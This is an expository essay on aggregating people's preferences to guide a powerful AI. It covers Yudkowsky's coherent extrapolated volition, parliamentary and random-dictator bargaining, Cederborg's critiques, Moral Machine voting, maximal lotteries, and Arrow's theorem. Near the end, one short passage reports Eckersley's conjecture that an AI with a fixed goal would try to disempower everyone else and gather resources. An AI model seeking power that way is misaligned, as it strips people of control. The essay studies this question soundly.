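Suppose that Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knew this would not simply hand him A, because he asked for it only to get the diamond. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred wants in this sense, as opposed to what he decides. To extrapolate someone's volition is to predict what they would choose after four improvements:

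- **They know more.** Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- **They think faster.** Someone with a clumsy plan for reaching a banana thinks for another week and finds an easy one.
- **They are more the people they wish they were.** Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded. His volition therefore doesn't include the murder.
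- **They have grown up further together.** People form their opinions in company, so the AI has to model their conversations as well as their private thoughts.

Yudkowsky describes three things that can make such a prediction less trustworthy. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when the result depends on chance. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. He would not let people extrapolate one another very far. He thinks a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees should have the final say, because humans are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good.

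### Acting only where wishes agree

Extrapolated wishes are coherent when many people share them strongly and few strongly oppose them. Yudkowsky would require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. That would be a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with cheesecake.

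A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, makes a similar point. Nearly everybody would object to being turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. People would probably go on disagreeing about pizza toppings, so it should leave those alone. Yudkowsky expected the AI to give humanity emergency help and perhaps a few background rules, without managing the details of anyone's life. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, it should ask its programmers or shut down safely rather than guess.

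CEV is also meant to be only a starting point. The AI would use people's extrapolated volitions to determine what should run in CEV's place, which might be a constitution, a different AI or nothing at all. This gives humanity a chance to undo the programmers' mistakes. The ability to change course is also Yudkowsky's reason for not starting with an AI that serves each person separately. People could use a collective procedure to give everyone a world of their own, but once they were in separate worlds, they would have no procedure for deciding to become a collective again.

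### Why rivals might accept the procedure

People who disagree about an answer can still agree on how to look for it. Arbital gives the example of two physicists whose figures for the mass of the electron differ by a factor of a million. Neither would let an AI be programmed with the other's figure, and neither wants one halfway between, but both could accept an AI that works out the mass from the evidence. Similarly, Ana and Chloe might agree to have an AI extrapolate their wishes without knowing what it will find.

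Yudkowsky tests the idea on an extreme case, a team of al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to build a superintelligence and afraid of getting it wrong. They ask themselves what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew with the same task. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, so they need advice that he would also want them to follow. Their best advice is to distrust his present opinions, extrapolate what he would think if he were wiser, and include the whole world in the extrapolation, since they can't persuade him to include only Muslims. They can accept the same advice because they expect people who learn more to see the truth of Islam.

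Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. The terrorists and the atheist accept the procedure because each side expects it to prove them right, and at least one side is wrong. The losers may then want to leave, as Chloe would after losing the bet on fusion. That would be a problem for a procedure meant partly to give people nothing to fight over.

The procedure also needs a rule for how much each person counts. Arbital favours equal weight for everyone now alive, as the obvious point for people to agree on. A comment below the article disputes this, since a rich person might propose weights based on present influence, and someone with many children might want to count future generations. Equal weights would also take power away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, whose consent a project needs if it wants to avoid conflict.

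Another question is whether anyone should look at the result before the AI acts on it. If the ancient Greeks had built such an AI, they might have overruled it because the future it planned had no glorious deaths in battle. But if they hadn't looked, they might have missed a fatal bug. Yudkowsky's compromise is a "Last Judge", one broad-minded person who sees the result and can only say yes or no. He admits the job would be hard, because even a good future would contain things that horrify people today, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified most Americans of 1800.

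### Coherence postpones the choice of a rule

Ana, Ben and Chloe all prefer any of their three plans to no deal. If that preference survived extrapolation, their wishes would cohere on having the AI carry out one of the plans, but not on which one.

More knowledge might bring the partners closer together. Yudkowsky expects many disagreements to disappear once people have the facts and have thought them through. He also suggests that kindness adds up across a population while hatred cancels out. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. These are reasons to hope for agreement on broad matters. But if the numbers in the table already describe what the partners would want after every improvement, there is nothing left to correct, and they still need a rule for combining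 their preferences.

*Preferences*, Vallinder's outline for a dissertation on this subject, separates three questions: how to find out what people prefer, how to extrapolate those preferences, and how to combine them if they still conflict. Yudkowsky's paper is mostly about the second. On the third, it says coherence will reflect the "balance, concentration, and strength" of people's volitions, but it gives no formula for any of them. Comparing the strength of Ana's and Chloe's wishes is the same interpersonal comparison that has been a problem for every rule based on a sum.

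Yudkowsky withdrew even this before finishing the paper. He decided that a large enough majority might need the power to rewrite the rules outright, because requiring compromise at every step could make the programmers' first attempt almost impossible to correct. He then moved his remarks on coherence from the core proposal to a list of features that people might later choose for a pleasant world.

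If nothing coheres, Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything in the required sense. The programmers could then try another reasonable definition of "want", but only a few, since a team that tried sixteen would be looking for one that gave the answer it liked. Arbital offers a more practical suggestion for a helper who can bring only one kind of juice to two people who want different kinds. If there is no juice that both like, the helper could choose one that the first likes and the second doesn't mind, tossing a coin to decide who gets their way. The article mentions this aggregation rule only in passing.

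The gap matters most when a majority doesn't care about a minority. Yudkowsky considers a world in which 80 percent of people remain selfish however far the AI extrapolates them. They might vote to let anyone create conscious beings and torture them, or to exclude the other 20 percent from later votes. He calls this "a real possibility" but still refuses to add a bill of rights. He thinks that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and he would not want al-Qaeda's programmers to add theirs. The Last Judge would be the remaining protection.

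### Goertzel's alternative: people as they are

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel (2010) objects to the extrapolation itself by retelling the story of Fred. In his version, Fred wants to marry Susie and says he loves her intelligence and looks. The real reason is that she reminds him of his mother, and an improved Fred would be disgusted by the match. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, Fred's volition doesn't include the marriage. Goertzel thinks most people would be wary of an AI that told them this. On this view, part of being human is finding out such things for oneself, and an AI that arranged the world around Fred's future insights would take that away from him.

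Goertzel's AI would take the goals and beliefs that people actually have and search for a single combined set that does well on four criteria: logical consistency, a short description, average similarity to what people hold, and evidence for its beliefs. The AI can therefore reject a false belief that the evidence contradicts, without anyone having to predict what kind of person Fred will become.

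This is closer to an aggregation rule than Yudkowsky's "coherence" is, but it is a large family of rules. Consider only the requirement of average similarity, and suppose three people want to spend 0, 10 and 80 percent of a budget on space travel. The figure with the smallest average distance from theirs is 10 percent. Squaring the distances before averaging makes the best figure 30 percent, and counting only the largest distance makes it 40. Designers also have to choose a measure of simplicity, a standard of evidence and a way to weigh the four criteria against one another. Goertzel expects different groups to argue over these settings. He suspects that CEV would have just as many if anyone wrote it out in full, and one of those might determine whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie.

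Goertzel concedes that his method would carry over more of humanity's bad side. Counting only the goals that people show in a reflective mood could reduce this by excluding those they show in a rage, but it would still include goals rooted in calm, settled hatred.

### A parliament for one person's moral doubts

The best-known attempt to fill the gap in CEV uses an idea developed for a different problem, moral uncertainty. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) asked what someone should do when they are unsure which moral theory is true. He suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

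Suppose someone gives egoism a probability of 90 percent and utilitarianism 10 percent. The egoist delegates win most votes, but the utilitarian delegates can give up their influence on minor matters in return for concessions on what they care about most. The person might then live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on risks to humanity's survival.

If a simple majority decided every vote, the egoists would never need to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if the parliament would draw its decision by chance, with each option's probability equal to its share of the votes. A group with 10 percent of the votes then seems to have a 10 percent chance of winning, which gives it something to bargain with. In reality the option with the most votes always wins, so the person never has to act on an unlucky draw.

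*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea further with the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40 percent credence to the view that only human welfare matters, 30 percent to one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10 percent to one that counts all animals, and 20 percent to one that forbids eating pork. If she followed her most probable theory, she would order the pie, although she is 60 percent confident that this is wrong. In the parliament, most of the other delegates have a lot to gain from a different dinner, while the delegates for human welfare have little to lose and can give up the pork in exchange for votes on another matter. Newberry and Ord prefer voting with proportional chances because it resists the tyranny of the majority, but they describe the parliament as a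 family of methods, since it could use many voting rules.

### The random dictator

Arbital applies the parliament to people, so that a minority with a strong wish can outweigh a majority with a weak one. For example, vegans would not need to take over the AI to protect animals. Few people would gain much from cruelty to animals in a world of plenty, so a small group that cared a great deal could concentrate its influence on preventing it. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg calls this design parliamentarian CEV. Under it, each of billions of people has a delegate who knows that person's extrapolated wishes and votes on what AI to build next.

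Without a deal, each delegate would vote for the future their own person likes best, and the delegates believe chance will settle the vote. The fallback is therefore a random dictator, a rule that picks one person at random and does what that person wants.

On its own, a random dictator treats everyone alike and needs no interpersonal comparisons. People also have no reason to lie about their favourite, because their answer matters only if the draw picks them. But a random dictator ignores compromises. Plan Q is worth 5 to everyone, yet it has no chance of winning because it is nobody's favourite.

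| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator (P with probability 1/3, R with 2/3) | 4 | 5.67 | 5 |
| Plan Q | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Nash solution with no deal as the fallback | 5.625 | 5 | 4.5 |

If the random dictator is the fallback, the Nash solution is the fallback itself, because no other lottery is at least as good for all three delegates. Ben likes P and Q equally, so he will refuse any lottery that gives R less than a 2/3 chance. Ana then needs the whole remaining third to go to P, or she will get less than 4.

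Bostrom's trick then makes things worse for Ana. Her delegate votes for P and the other two vote for R. The delegates believe this gives P a 1/3 chance, but the AI carries out whichever option gets the most votes, which is R. Ana gets 1, although her delegate negotiated as if she could expect 4.

### When a few people want to hurt the rest

Unlike the moral theories in Kira's head, people can be harmed when they lose a vote. Cederborg imagines a small group of fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment an AI can devise. If the draw made one of these fanatics dictator, the harm to everyone else would be far greater than the benefit they could get from any good future.

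In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky put numbers on the problem. Suppose that 1 percent of people would create a hell for everyone else, worth −100 to each victim, while the best future is worth +1 and getting nothing is worth 0. If the other 99 percent agree on the best future, each of them expects

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

from the fallback. Getting nothing is better than that, so they would hand the whole future to the 1 percent in exchange for a promise not to create the hell.

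The worse the punishment, the smaller the group that can do this. If the hell is worth −1,000,000, about one person in a million is enough, or roughly 8,000 in a world of eight billion. A superintelligence would probably be very good at devising punishments, so the group could be even smaller.

The calculation shows how much the majority would be willing to give up, but how much it actually loses depends on what the minority wants and how the delegates bargain. Suppose 100 delegates, one of them hostile, reach the Nash solution by dividing the world's resources. If the hostile delegate values the hell only as much as owning everything, it gets about 2 percent. If it values the hell 50 times as much, it gets about half, and if it values it 100 times as much, it will accept nothing less than everything. The parliament therefore rewards people for how intensely they hate. This problem differs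 from that of bargainers who invent threats to get a better deal, because these people really want the hell.

Cederborg's own version is grimmer, because the majority may have to accept actual punishment. Suppose the worst punishment is worth −10,000 to a heretic and a lesser one −50. If 1 percent of people are fanatics, the heretics expect about −99 from the fallback, so they prefer the certainty of the lesser punishment. The fanatics will agree if they value the lesser punishment at least a hundredth as much as the worst one. Both sides then vote for it, and the AI carries it out. The heretics' delegates accept this deal only because the procedure misleads them into believing they risk the worst punishment. Without a deal, the fanatics would have lost the vote by 99 to 1, and nobody would have been punished.

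The same thing can happen in a small group. Suppose Dan joins Ana, Ben and Chloe and wants a plan H, which is worth 10 to him and −20 to each of them. Plans P, Q and R are worth 0 to him. A draw among the four plans is now worth −2 to Ana, −0.75 to Ben and −1.25 to Chloe. All three would rather get nothing than accept this draw. If the fallback were no deal instead of a draw, they could refuse plan H, and Dan's preference for it would give him no power over them.

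Yudkowsky agreed that Cederborg had given "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator as a negotiation baseline". He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. The Arbital article had already recommended that anyone's first advanced AI perform limited tasks and that CEV be left for later.

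### Allowing only changes that everyone prefers

One fix is to keep the draw but let the winner choose only a future that makes nobody worse off than they would be without a superintelligence. This rules out the fanatics' hell and Dan's plan H but still allows P, Q and R.

Cederborg replied that there might be no such futures. Suppose Dan thinks that any powerful AI has a duty to punish the other three, and that a world run by an AI that neglects this duty is worse than a world with no powerful AI. He will veto P, Q and R, and the others will veto H. Among billions of people, two like Dan would be enough to block every improvement for anyone, if each person counted as a heretic to at least one of them.

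One critic of this argument imagined ten people and a machine that can make 20 cakes. Nine just want cake. The tenth is a fanatic who gains a unit of utility from every cake he gets and loses one for every cake somebody else gets. If he gets 11 cakes and the others get one each, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 units and each of the others gains 1. The division is unfair, but everyone prefers it to no cake. Deals remain possible as long as hostile people will accept something in return for tolerating others.

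No offer would win over Cederborg's fanatic, so the dispute is about whether anyone like that would remain after extrapolation. The critic doubted it, because fanatics already put up with trade that benefits people they despise, and they might accept an AI that was unable to punish and so had no duty to. Cederborg answered that building such an AI would just be another way of failing to punish. Cederborg has the stronger case here, because even if only one person in a billion held such a view, there would be eight of them, each with a veto. The designers could leave these people out of the test, but the designers would then have to decide whose objections count, and anyone left out would lose the test's protection.

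### Dropping the draw, or vetting the result

Delegates who knew that the most popular option would win would have no reason to fear a fanatical 1 percent, but also no reason to bargain with a minority of 49 percent. Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) notes that a narrow majority in ordinary politics can't oppress such a large minority without sacrifice or risk, and will hesitate to start a civil war over something it barely cares about. A superintelligence that enforced the majority's wishes would remove that restraint.

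The Arbital article describes another safeguard, for a world where 90 percent of people turn out to be selfish. The AI first extrapolates everyone's volition, and then extrapolates the volition of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions. The contributors' extrapolated volition can accept or reject the first result but can't edit it. If it rejects the result, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore everybody else's welfare if it had unchecked power. If the contributors' volition rejects the new result too, the AI shuts down.

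The filter is fair in a sense, since someone who would exclude others has little reason to complain about being excluded. It could also remove the fanatics. But it applies only if the contributors object, so everyone else depends on the contributors' good will. It also provides no way to combine the wishes that pass through it, and decent people can still want incompatible things, as Ana and Chloe do.

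### Bargaining twice

The two-round bargain described earlier, which starts from a fallback in which everyone dies, removes hostile wishes without judging anyone's character. In the first round, the AI replaces each person's utility function with

(utility of a future) = (the highest utility the person could get from it, whatever experiences other people had).

This calculation holds fixed Dan's own experiences and any facts about the world that nobody experiences. He can use his influence to improve those, but he gains nothing from Chloe's suffering.

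Suppose the first round gives Dan and Chloe private lives worth 10 to each. The second round restores their full preferences. Dan loses 4 because Chloe goes unpunished, so his fallback is 6 and hers is 10. He may still offer her something in return for a small humiliation, but she can refuse any deal worth less than 10 to her, whereas under the random dictator she had to make concessions to him to be left alone.

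This is the most promising of the repairs, but it has loopholes. Dan might want to experience a perfect simulation of Chloe's suffering. The simulation would be part of his own experiences, so the first round would count his wish, even though the simulated Chloe might suffer as much as the real one. The method's inventor hopes to define utility functions so that nobody's preferences can depend on running another person's mind, but has not shown how. People the AI creates later would also have no delegate. The inventor admits that some private worlds might contain people created only for the world's owner to dominate, but still thinks this is much better than extinction.

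The method also requires information about what people want. The inventor suggests giving each person an AI lawyer to bargain for them, so that nobody loses by being a poor negotiator. But a lawyer could gain by claiming that futures its client would find acceptable are worse than death, since that would remove those futures from the negotiation. If enough lawyers did this, no acceptable future would remain, and the bargain would end at the fallback, in which everyone dies.

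### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg's preferred repair is to restrict which preferences the AI may consider. The AI would count a preference about a man called Steve only if the preference showed concern for his well-being or he approved of the AI counting it. The same would hold for everyone else. The fanatics would keep their influence over the rest of the future, but the AI would ignore their wish to punish Steve, so his delegate would not have to make concessions to prevent the punishment.

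Cederborg argues that any AI that does what a large group wants will adopt some preferences about Steve, and that he will have almost no influence over which, because he is one person among billions. This is true of every version of CEV and of an AI that follows a majority vote. A powerful AI could hurt Steve far more than any person or government could. Cederborg concludes that launching such an AI would be bad for most individuals in expectation, even if it worked exactly as intended, and that a safe design must give each person a say over the preferences the AI adopts about them, though this alone would not make it safe.

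Steve would almost certainly have little influence. But Cederborg's conclusion also requires a substantial risk that the group's wishes about him would be hostile, and the size of that risk depends on the rule for combining preferences. Under Yudkowsky's original version of coherence, the victims' strong objections would count against any plan to harm them, and hatreds with different targets would tend to cancel. The parliament removed that protection by making victims bargain with people who wanted to hurt them. Cederborg's argument is therefore strongest against the parliament, although Yudkowsky's selfish 80 percent would endanger the rest under the original version too.

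The rule would also need a definition of a preference "about" Steve. Somebody who wants a dam that would flood his house may have no opinion of him. If the rule covered everything that affects him, every person would have a veto over almost everything, and there might again be no future that all could accept. A fanatic who believed that punishment would save Steve's soul could also describe the wish to punish him as concern for his well-being. Cederborg accepts that decisions about many borderline cases would be arbitrary, but thinks the clear cases are enough to rule out some dangerous designs.

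In the case of the four partners, the rule would disregard Dan's wish to hurt the others, so they would no longer have to give him the project. It would not help them choose between P, Q and R, because Ana and Chloe disagree about those plans without wishing each other harm.

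## Voting on a machine's moral choices

The delegates in CEV's parliament vote as people might if they were wiser, but a machine can also poll people as they are. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built an early system of this kind for a driverless car that has lost its brakes and can't avoid killing somebody. They used answers from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors saw two possible outcomes of such an accident and picked the one the car should choose. In one dilemma, the car could either hit pedestrians crossing on a green light, including a doctor and a cat, or sacrifice its passengers, including two elderly people and a girl.

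### From 18 million answers to one formula

The system works in four steps:

1. Visitors judge pairs of outcomes, 13 in a session. The data set holds 18,254,285 judgments from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.
2. A program fits a model to each voter. It describes every outcome by 23 numbers, such as whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many pregnant women, male athletes or dogs are among them. The voter's score for an outcome is a weighted sum of these numbers plus random noise. The program chooses the weights that make the voter's actual answers most likely.
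3. The program averages the weights over all voters.
4. In an accident, the car uses the average model to predict how voters would rank its options, and applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings.

The researchers meant the car to take the last step only if no technical way out remained and the law gave no answer.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the car's choice of voting rule hardly matters. In the average model, voters' scores for each outcome differ only by random noise around the same value. The outcome with the highest average score therefore wins, or at least ties, under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike and never hurts an outcome's chances when a voter ranks it higher. The car can choose that outcome without running a vote.

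The averaging in step 3 therefore determines the decision, and it amounts to adding up the voters' scores, as in Harsanyi's theorem. It also compares the strength of preferences between people, because the model treats everyone's answers as equally noisy and so counts consistent answers as strong preferences. A visitor who always spares the larger group gets bigger weights, and so more influence, than one who usually does.

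To test the averaging, the team took 3,000 dilemmas, drew simulated votes from the individual models and counted them with a standard voting rule. The winner matched the average model's choice in 98.2 percent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 percent of those with ten. The average model can therefore stand in for the 1.3 million individual models, but the test doesn't show that those models resemble the visitors. The team couldn't check that because nobody knew how the visitors would vote on a new dilemma.

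Fourteen answers are few for estimating 23 weights. In a simulation with 20 voters and ten features per option, the system found the right winner 84.3 percent of the time after 30 answers per voter and 92.4 percent after 100. A later project for a food charity in Pittsburgh polled a few dozen people who knew the work. Many answered as many as 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90 percent accuracy.

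Even a perfect prediction of the vote might be a poor guide to what the car should do. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) notes that Edmond Awad, one of the researchers behind the website, said its original purpose was purely descriptive. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) contrasts moral polls with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the true weight, but moral judgments can't be checked on a scale. Their average tends to reflect the majority's view, which in parts of Europe includes prejudice against Roma. Partners who want to settle a conflict rather than discover a moral truth can accept that their judgments can't be checked this way, but they still have to worry about how a majority will treat everyone else.

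### How averaging treats a minority

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) model a population of two groups, each in full agreement internally, and ask how often the smaller group prevails when the two disagree. They represent each group's weights as a vector and give all vectors the same length, so that more consistent people don't count for more. The angle between the vectors measures how much the groups disagree. At 90 degrees they disagree on half of all pairs of options, and at 180 degrees they disagree on every pair.

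The average arrow lies between the two. The minority's share of disputes is the angle between the average and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. For a minority of 30 percent, this formula gives the following results:

| Angle between the groups | Pairs they disagree about | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
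| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |

When the groups' arrows are averaged, the minority always wins a smaller share of the disputes than its share of the population. It wins least when the arrows point in nearly opposite directions, because they mostly cancel and what remains points where the majority wants to go. Minorities still win more under averaging than they would if the groups decided each dilemma separately by simple majority, in which case the minority would win nothing. The smaller share is an objection to averaging only if 30 percent of the people should win 30 percent of the disputes.

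People who know how the system works can also lie about their preferences. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the other direction until the average exactly matches its own true preferences. The majority therefore wins every dispute if the two sides reach an equilibrium. With a minority of 30 percent, an equilibrium exists when the angle is below about 155 degrees. Above that, at least one side can always gain by changing its report. People voting on a powerful AI would have plenty of reason to lie, unlike visitors to the Moral Machine, a research website.

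Feffer and colleagues discuss the random dictator most favourably among the remedies. It draws one voter at random to settle each dispute, so a 30 percent minority wins 30 percent of the disputes and nobody has a reason to lie. They worry that it leaves a lot to chance and may not suit momentous decisions. Taking the median of each weight instead of the average also makes lying pointless in their model, but then the majority wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. They conclude that better formulas cannot replace discussion between people who disagree. The random dictator suits cars better than a superintelligence, because a fleet could draw a new voter for every accident, so each group would sometimes win, while an AI that settles the future might need only one draw.

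### Condorcet winners and the Borda count

Most voting rules need only rankings. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. In the three-partner example, plan R is the Condorcet winner because Ben and Chloe both prefer it to P and to Q, so it beats each by two votes to one.

The Borda count gives an option one point for each other option a voter ranks below it and half a point for each tie. If "no deal" is listed as a fourth option, R gets 1 point from Ana and 3 each from Ben and Chloe, for a total of 7. P and Q get 5.5 each.

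Both rules therefore choose R, which is worth 1 to Ana, although Q is worth 5 to her and P is worth 10. Ben helps to outvote her even though R is only slightly better for him than the other plans. His gain of one point of utility counts as much as her loss of nine because a ranking records only the order of the plans.

The two rules can also disagree. Suppose three people rank A above B above C, while two rank B above C above A. A is the Condorcet winner by three votes to two, but B wins the Borda count by 7 to 6 because everyone ranks it first or second. The Borda count is more favourable to compromises like B, but its result can depend on which options are listed. Ana could add two slightly worse copies of P, which everyone would rank just below it. P would then win the Borda count with 11.5 points, against 11 for R and 9.5 for Q, although R would still be the Condorcet winner.

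Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. If three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. Whichever option the group chooses, a majority would rather have another.

### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery handles such cycles by choosing an option at random, with suitable probabilities. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) defines it using majority margins. An option's margin over another is the number of people who prefer it minus the number who prefer the other. A lottery is maximal if its average margin against every option is zero or more. As with a good strategy in rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows the probabilities still can't find an option that beats it on average.

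For example, suppose two of nine voters rank the options ABC, four rank them BCA and three rank them CAB. A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three and C beats A by five. The maximal lottery selects A with probability 3/9, B with probability 5/9 and C with probability 1/9. Against A, the lottery loses by one vote when it selects B and wins by five when it selects C, so its expected margin is zero (5/9 × 1 = 1/9 × 5). Its expected margins against B and C are also zero.

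Brandl and Brandt prove that, under mild technical conditions, this is the only rule with two kinds of consistency. First, if two groups polled separately would both choose the same lottery, they also choose it when polled together. Second, if an option comes in several near-identical versions, those versions share the probability that a single version would have had, in the proportions they would get in a vote among themselves. Ana's trick with copies of P would therefore fail. No rule that picks winners without assigning probabilities can have the first kind of consistency and also stop copies from affecting the chances of other options.

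*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) presents maximal lotteries as one way to settle the eighteenth-century dispute between Borda and Condorcet. Maximal lotteries satisfy the property that scholars most associate with Borda's rule, agreement between separately polled groups, and they also always choose a Condorcet winner when one exists. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that a computer can find the probabilities efficiently and that the use of chance prevents some strategic voting.

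But the rule does not protect Ana. R is the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery chooses R with certainty, whereas a random dictator would give P a one-in-three chance. Maximal lotteries use chance only when majorities leave no clear winner, so a consistent majority gets everything it wants.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow asked whether any rule could turn people's rankings into a group ranking without such defects. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) presents it, concerns a finite group of at least two people and at least three options. No rule meets all of these conditions:

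- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking of the options, possibly with ties but without cycles.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

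Majority voting breaks the second condition when it produces a cycle. The Borda count breaks the last condition because whether P finishes above R can depend on where people rank the copies of P.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a related theorem about dishonest voting. It applies to any rule that picks a single winner without using chance, when voters can submit any ranking and at least three options can win. Every such rule either always picks one particular voter's favourite among those options or sometimes lets a voter get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

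Ana can do this under the Borda count. If she ranks Q first, P second, no deal third and R last, Q wins with 6.5 points to R's 6, and Ana gets 5 instead of 1. This ranking requires her to claim that she prefers no AI to plan R.

Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. If the partners can compare their utilities, adding them up gives a ranking that has no cycles, follows unanimous preferences and has no dictator. The order of any two plans then depends only on their utilities for those two. Amartya Sen showed that measuring each person's utilities is not enough to meet Arrow's conditions if those utilities can't be compared between people. The Nash solution avoids such comparisons, but its order of any two plans also depends on a third option, the fallback.

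Asking people for their utilities doesn't stop them from lying, since they can exaggerate, as Ana did under range normalisation. Gibbard's version of the theorem covers any procedure that doesn't use chance, whatever kind of information people report.

Lotteries offer another way around Arrow's theorem. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) shows that the theorem no longer holds if the options include all lotteries and preferences between lotteries may be cyclic. Only one rule then meets Arrow's other conditions and treats all voters equally. Under this rule, when one outcome is drawn from each of two lotteries, the group prefers the lottery whose outcome a randomly chosen voter is more likely to prefer. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), which applies the idea to AI, points out that the lottery at the top of this ranking is the maximal lottery.

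However, the rule ignores how much better or worse an outcome is. Suppose everyone agrees that a risky policy has a 51 percent chance of making the world slightly better and a 49 percent chance of ending it. The rule ranks this policy above leaving the world alone. It also conflicts with the way Ana, Ben and Chloe judge lotteries. For people who maximise expected utility, *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* finds that this escape from Arrow's theorem works only if each person sorts the options into two classes, good and bad. The rule is then approval voting, in which the option that the most people call good wins.

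As for lying, a random dictator escapes the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem because it uses chance.

### Should an AI have a utility function at all?

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) thinks Arrow's theorem may not apply to an AI, because the theorem depends on ruling out comparisons between people and on the need to stop people from lying. The concern about lying actually comes from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Eckersley is more worried about population ethics, which compares futures with different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that several plausible principles for such comparisons contradict one another.

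In one of his simpler proofs, a thousand people have excellent lives, each with a welfare of 100. Three changes follow:

1. Everyone's welfare rises to 101, and a vast number of new people appear with lives worth 1. This doesn't seem worse, since the original people gain and the new lives are worth living.
2. Everyone's welfare becomes 2. If the added group is large enough, this seems at least as good, because it helps a great many badly off people and removes the inequality.
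3. Everyone's welfare rises to 3, which is clearly better.

The final population must then be better than the first. Yet some population with excellent lives also seems at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. Each judgment is plausible, but together they rank the populations in a circle.

Eckersley concludes that an AI making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have a strict utility function, because it would have to reject one of these judgments with complete confidence. The AI could instead treat some populations as impossible to compare, though it would have to leave at least two of the comparisons open to break the circle. Or it could assign each comparison a probability of being right. If the circle has *n* steps, at least one of them must have a probability of 1/*n* or more of being wrong. With four steps, the best the AI can do is 75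 percent confidence in each.

This avoids false certainty, but the AI still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person or choose at random, and admits that none of these is ideal. Probabilities also bring back Condorcet's cycle inside a single machine. An AI that gives equal probability to the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB thinks A is probably better than B, B probably better than C and C probably better than A. If it always picks the option that is probably better from each pair it faces, it will go round in a circle. It could avoid this by attaching utilities to the competing views and maximising the average, but it would then have a single utility function again.

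*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Arrhenius's conclusion that the theorems challenge the existence of any satisfactory population ethics, which would be a problem for a human government as much as for a machine. The theorems don't affect the choice between P, Q and R, because the same three partners exist under every plan and a sum of their utilities ranks the plans without contradiction. They become relevant if the partners give future people a say, or if one partner cares how many people will live.

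Eckersley also conjectures that a powerful AI with a fixed, open-ended goal will almost always try to disempower everyone else, while one that is unsure of its goals will leave others alone unless they threaten many goals at once. The second claim is doubtful because money, computers and influence would help with almost any goal. An AI that didn't know which of ten goals was right would still have a reason to acquire these resources.

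### A narrow majority that would rather harm the rest

A Condorcet winner can be much worse for the losers than plan R is for Ana. In Cederborg's case, 51 percent of people mildly prefer to harm the other 49 percent. Suppose each member of the majority gains 1 unit from persecution and each victim loses 100. In a group of 100 people, the gains total 51 and the losses 4,900, so an AI that added up utilities on a common scale would reject persecution. But persecution wins a majority vote and is the Condorcet winner, so a maximal lottery selects it with certainty.

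The Borda count might protect the victims if there were a third option, such as stagnation, that everyone likes less than peace. If the majority ranks persecution first, peace second and stagnation third, and the minority ranks peace first and persecution last, peace wins by 149 points to 102. But if the majority lies and ranks peace last, persecution wins with 102 points, ahead of stagnation with 100 and peace with 98.

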